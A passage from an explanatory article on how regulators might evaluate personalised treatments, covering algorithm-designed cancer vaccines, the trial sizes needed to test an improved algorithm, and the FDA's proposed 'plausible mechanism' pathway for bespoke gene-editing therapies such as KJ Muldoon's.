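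Flu vaccines are a partial precedent. Manufacturers change the strains every year, and regulators don't ask them to prove again that the vaccine prevents flu. With the cancer vaccine, however, an algorithm makes a new choice for every patient, and the trial shows only that these choices help on average, so some of the vaccines may have done nothing.

This approach makes each additional product cheap to evaluate, but improving the procedure could be as slow as before. Suppose Moderna develops a better algorithm that reduces recurrences by a further 10%. By the formula used for kidney failure, a trial comparing the new version with the old one would need

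42 ÷ (ln 0.9)² ≈ 3,800 recurrences

which is more than 40 times as many as it takes to show that a treatment halves the risk. The company would probably have to rely on a proxy, such as whether patients' immune cells respond to the chosen mutations. At least it could collect that data quickly. With 34 mutations per vaccine, a trial with 500 vaccinated patients could check up to 17,000 of the algorithm's predictions about immune responses. Researchers would still need to establish that stronger responses lead to fewer recurrences.

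Gene editing may suit the approach even better. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing therapy that researchers had designed in about six months for his mutation. It combined a delivery particle, an editing enzyme and a short guide sequence that leads the enzyme to the right place in the DNA. To treat some other patients, researchers might need to change little more than the guide.

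In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments like this. The agency would move towards approval if several patients in a row did well on different versions from the same manufacturer. A large trial is impossible when only one person has the mutation, so the pathway relies instead on knowledge of the cause and close observation of each patient. Follow-up would have to continue for years because an edit in the wrong place could cause cancer long after treatment.

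The pathway depends on knowing the cause of the disease beforehand. In KJ's case, a single faulty gene stopped his liver from clearing ammonia, and a blood test could show whether the treatment was helping. Common diseases such as chronic kidney disease rarely have one fault to correct, so a developer would first have to find out which change helps patients.
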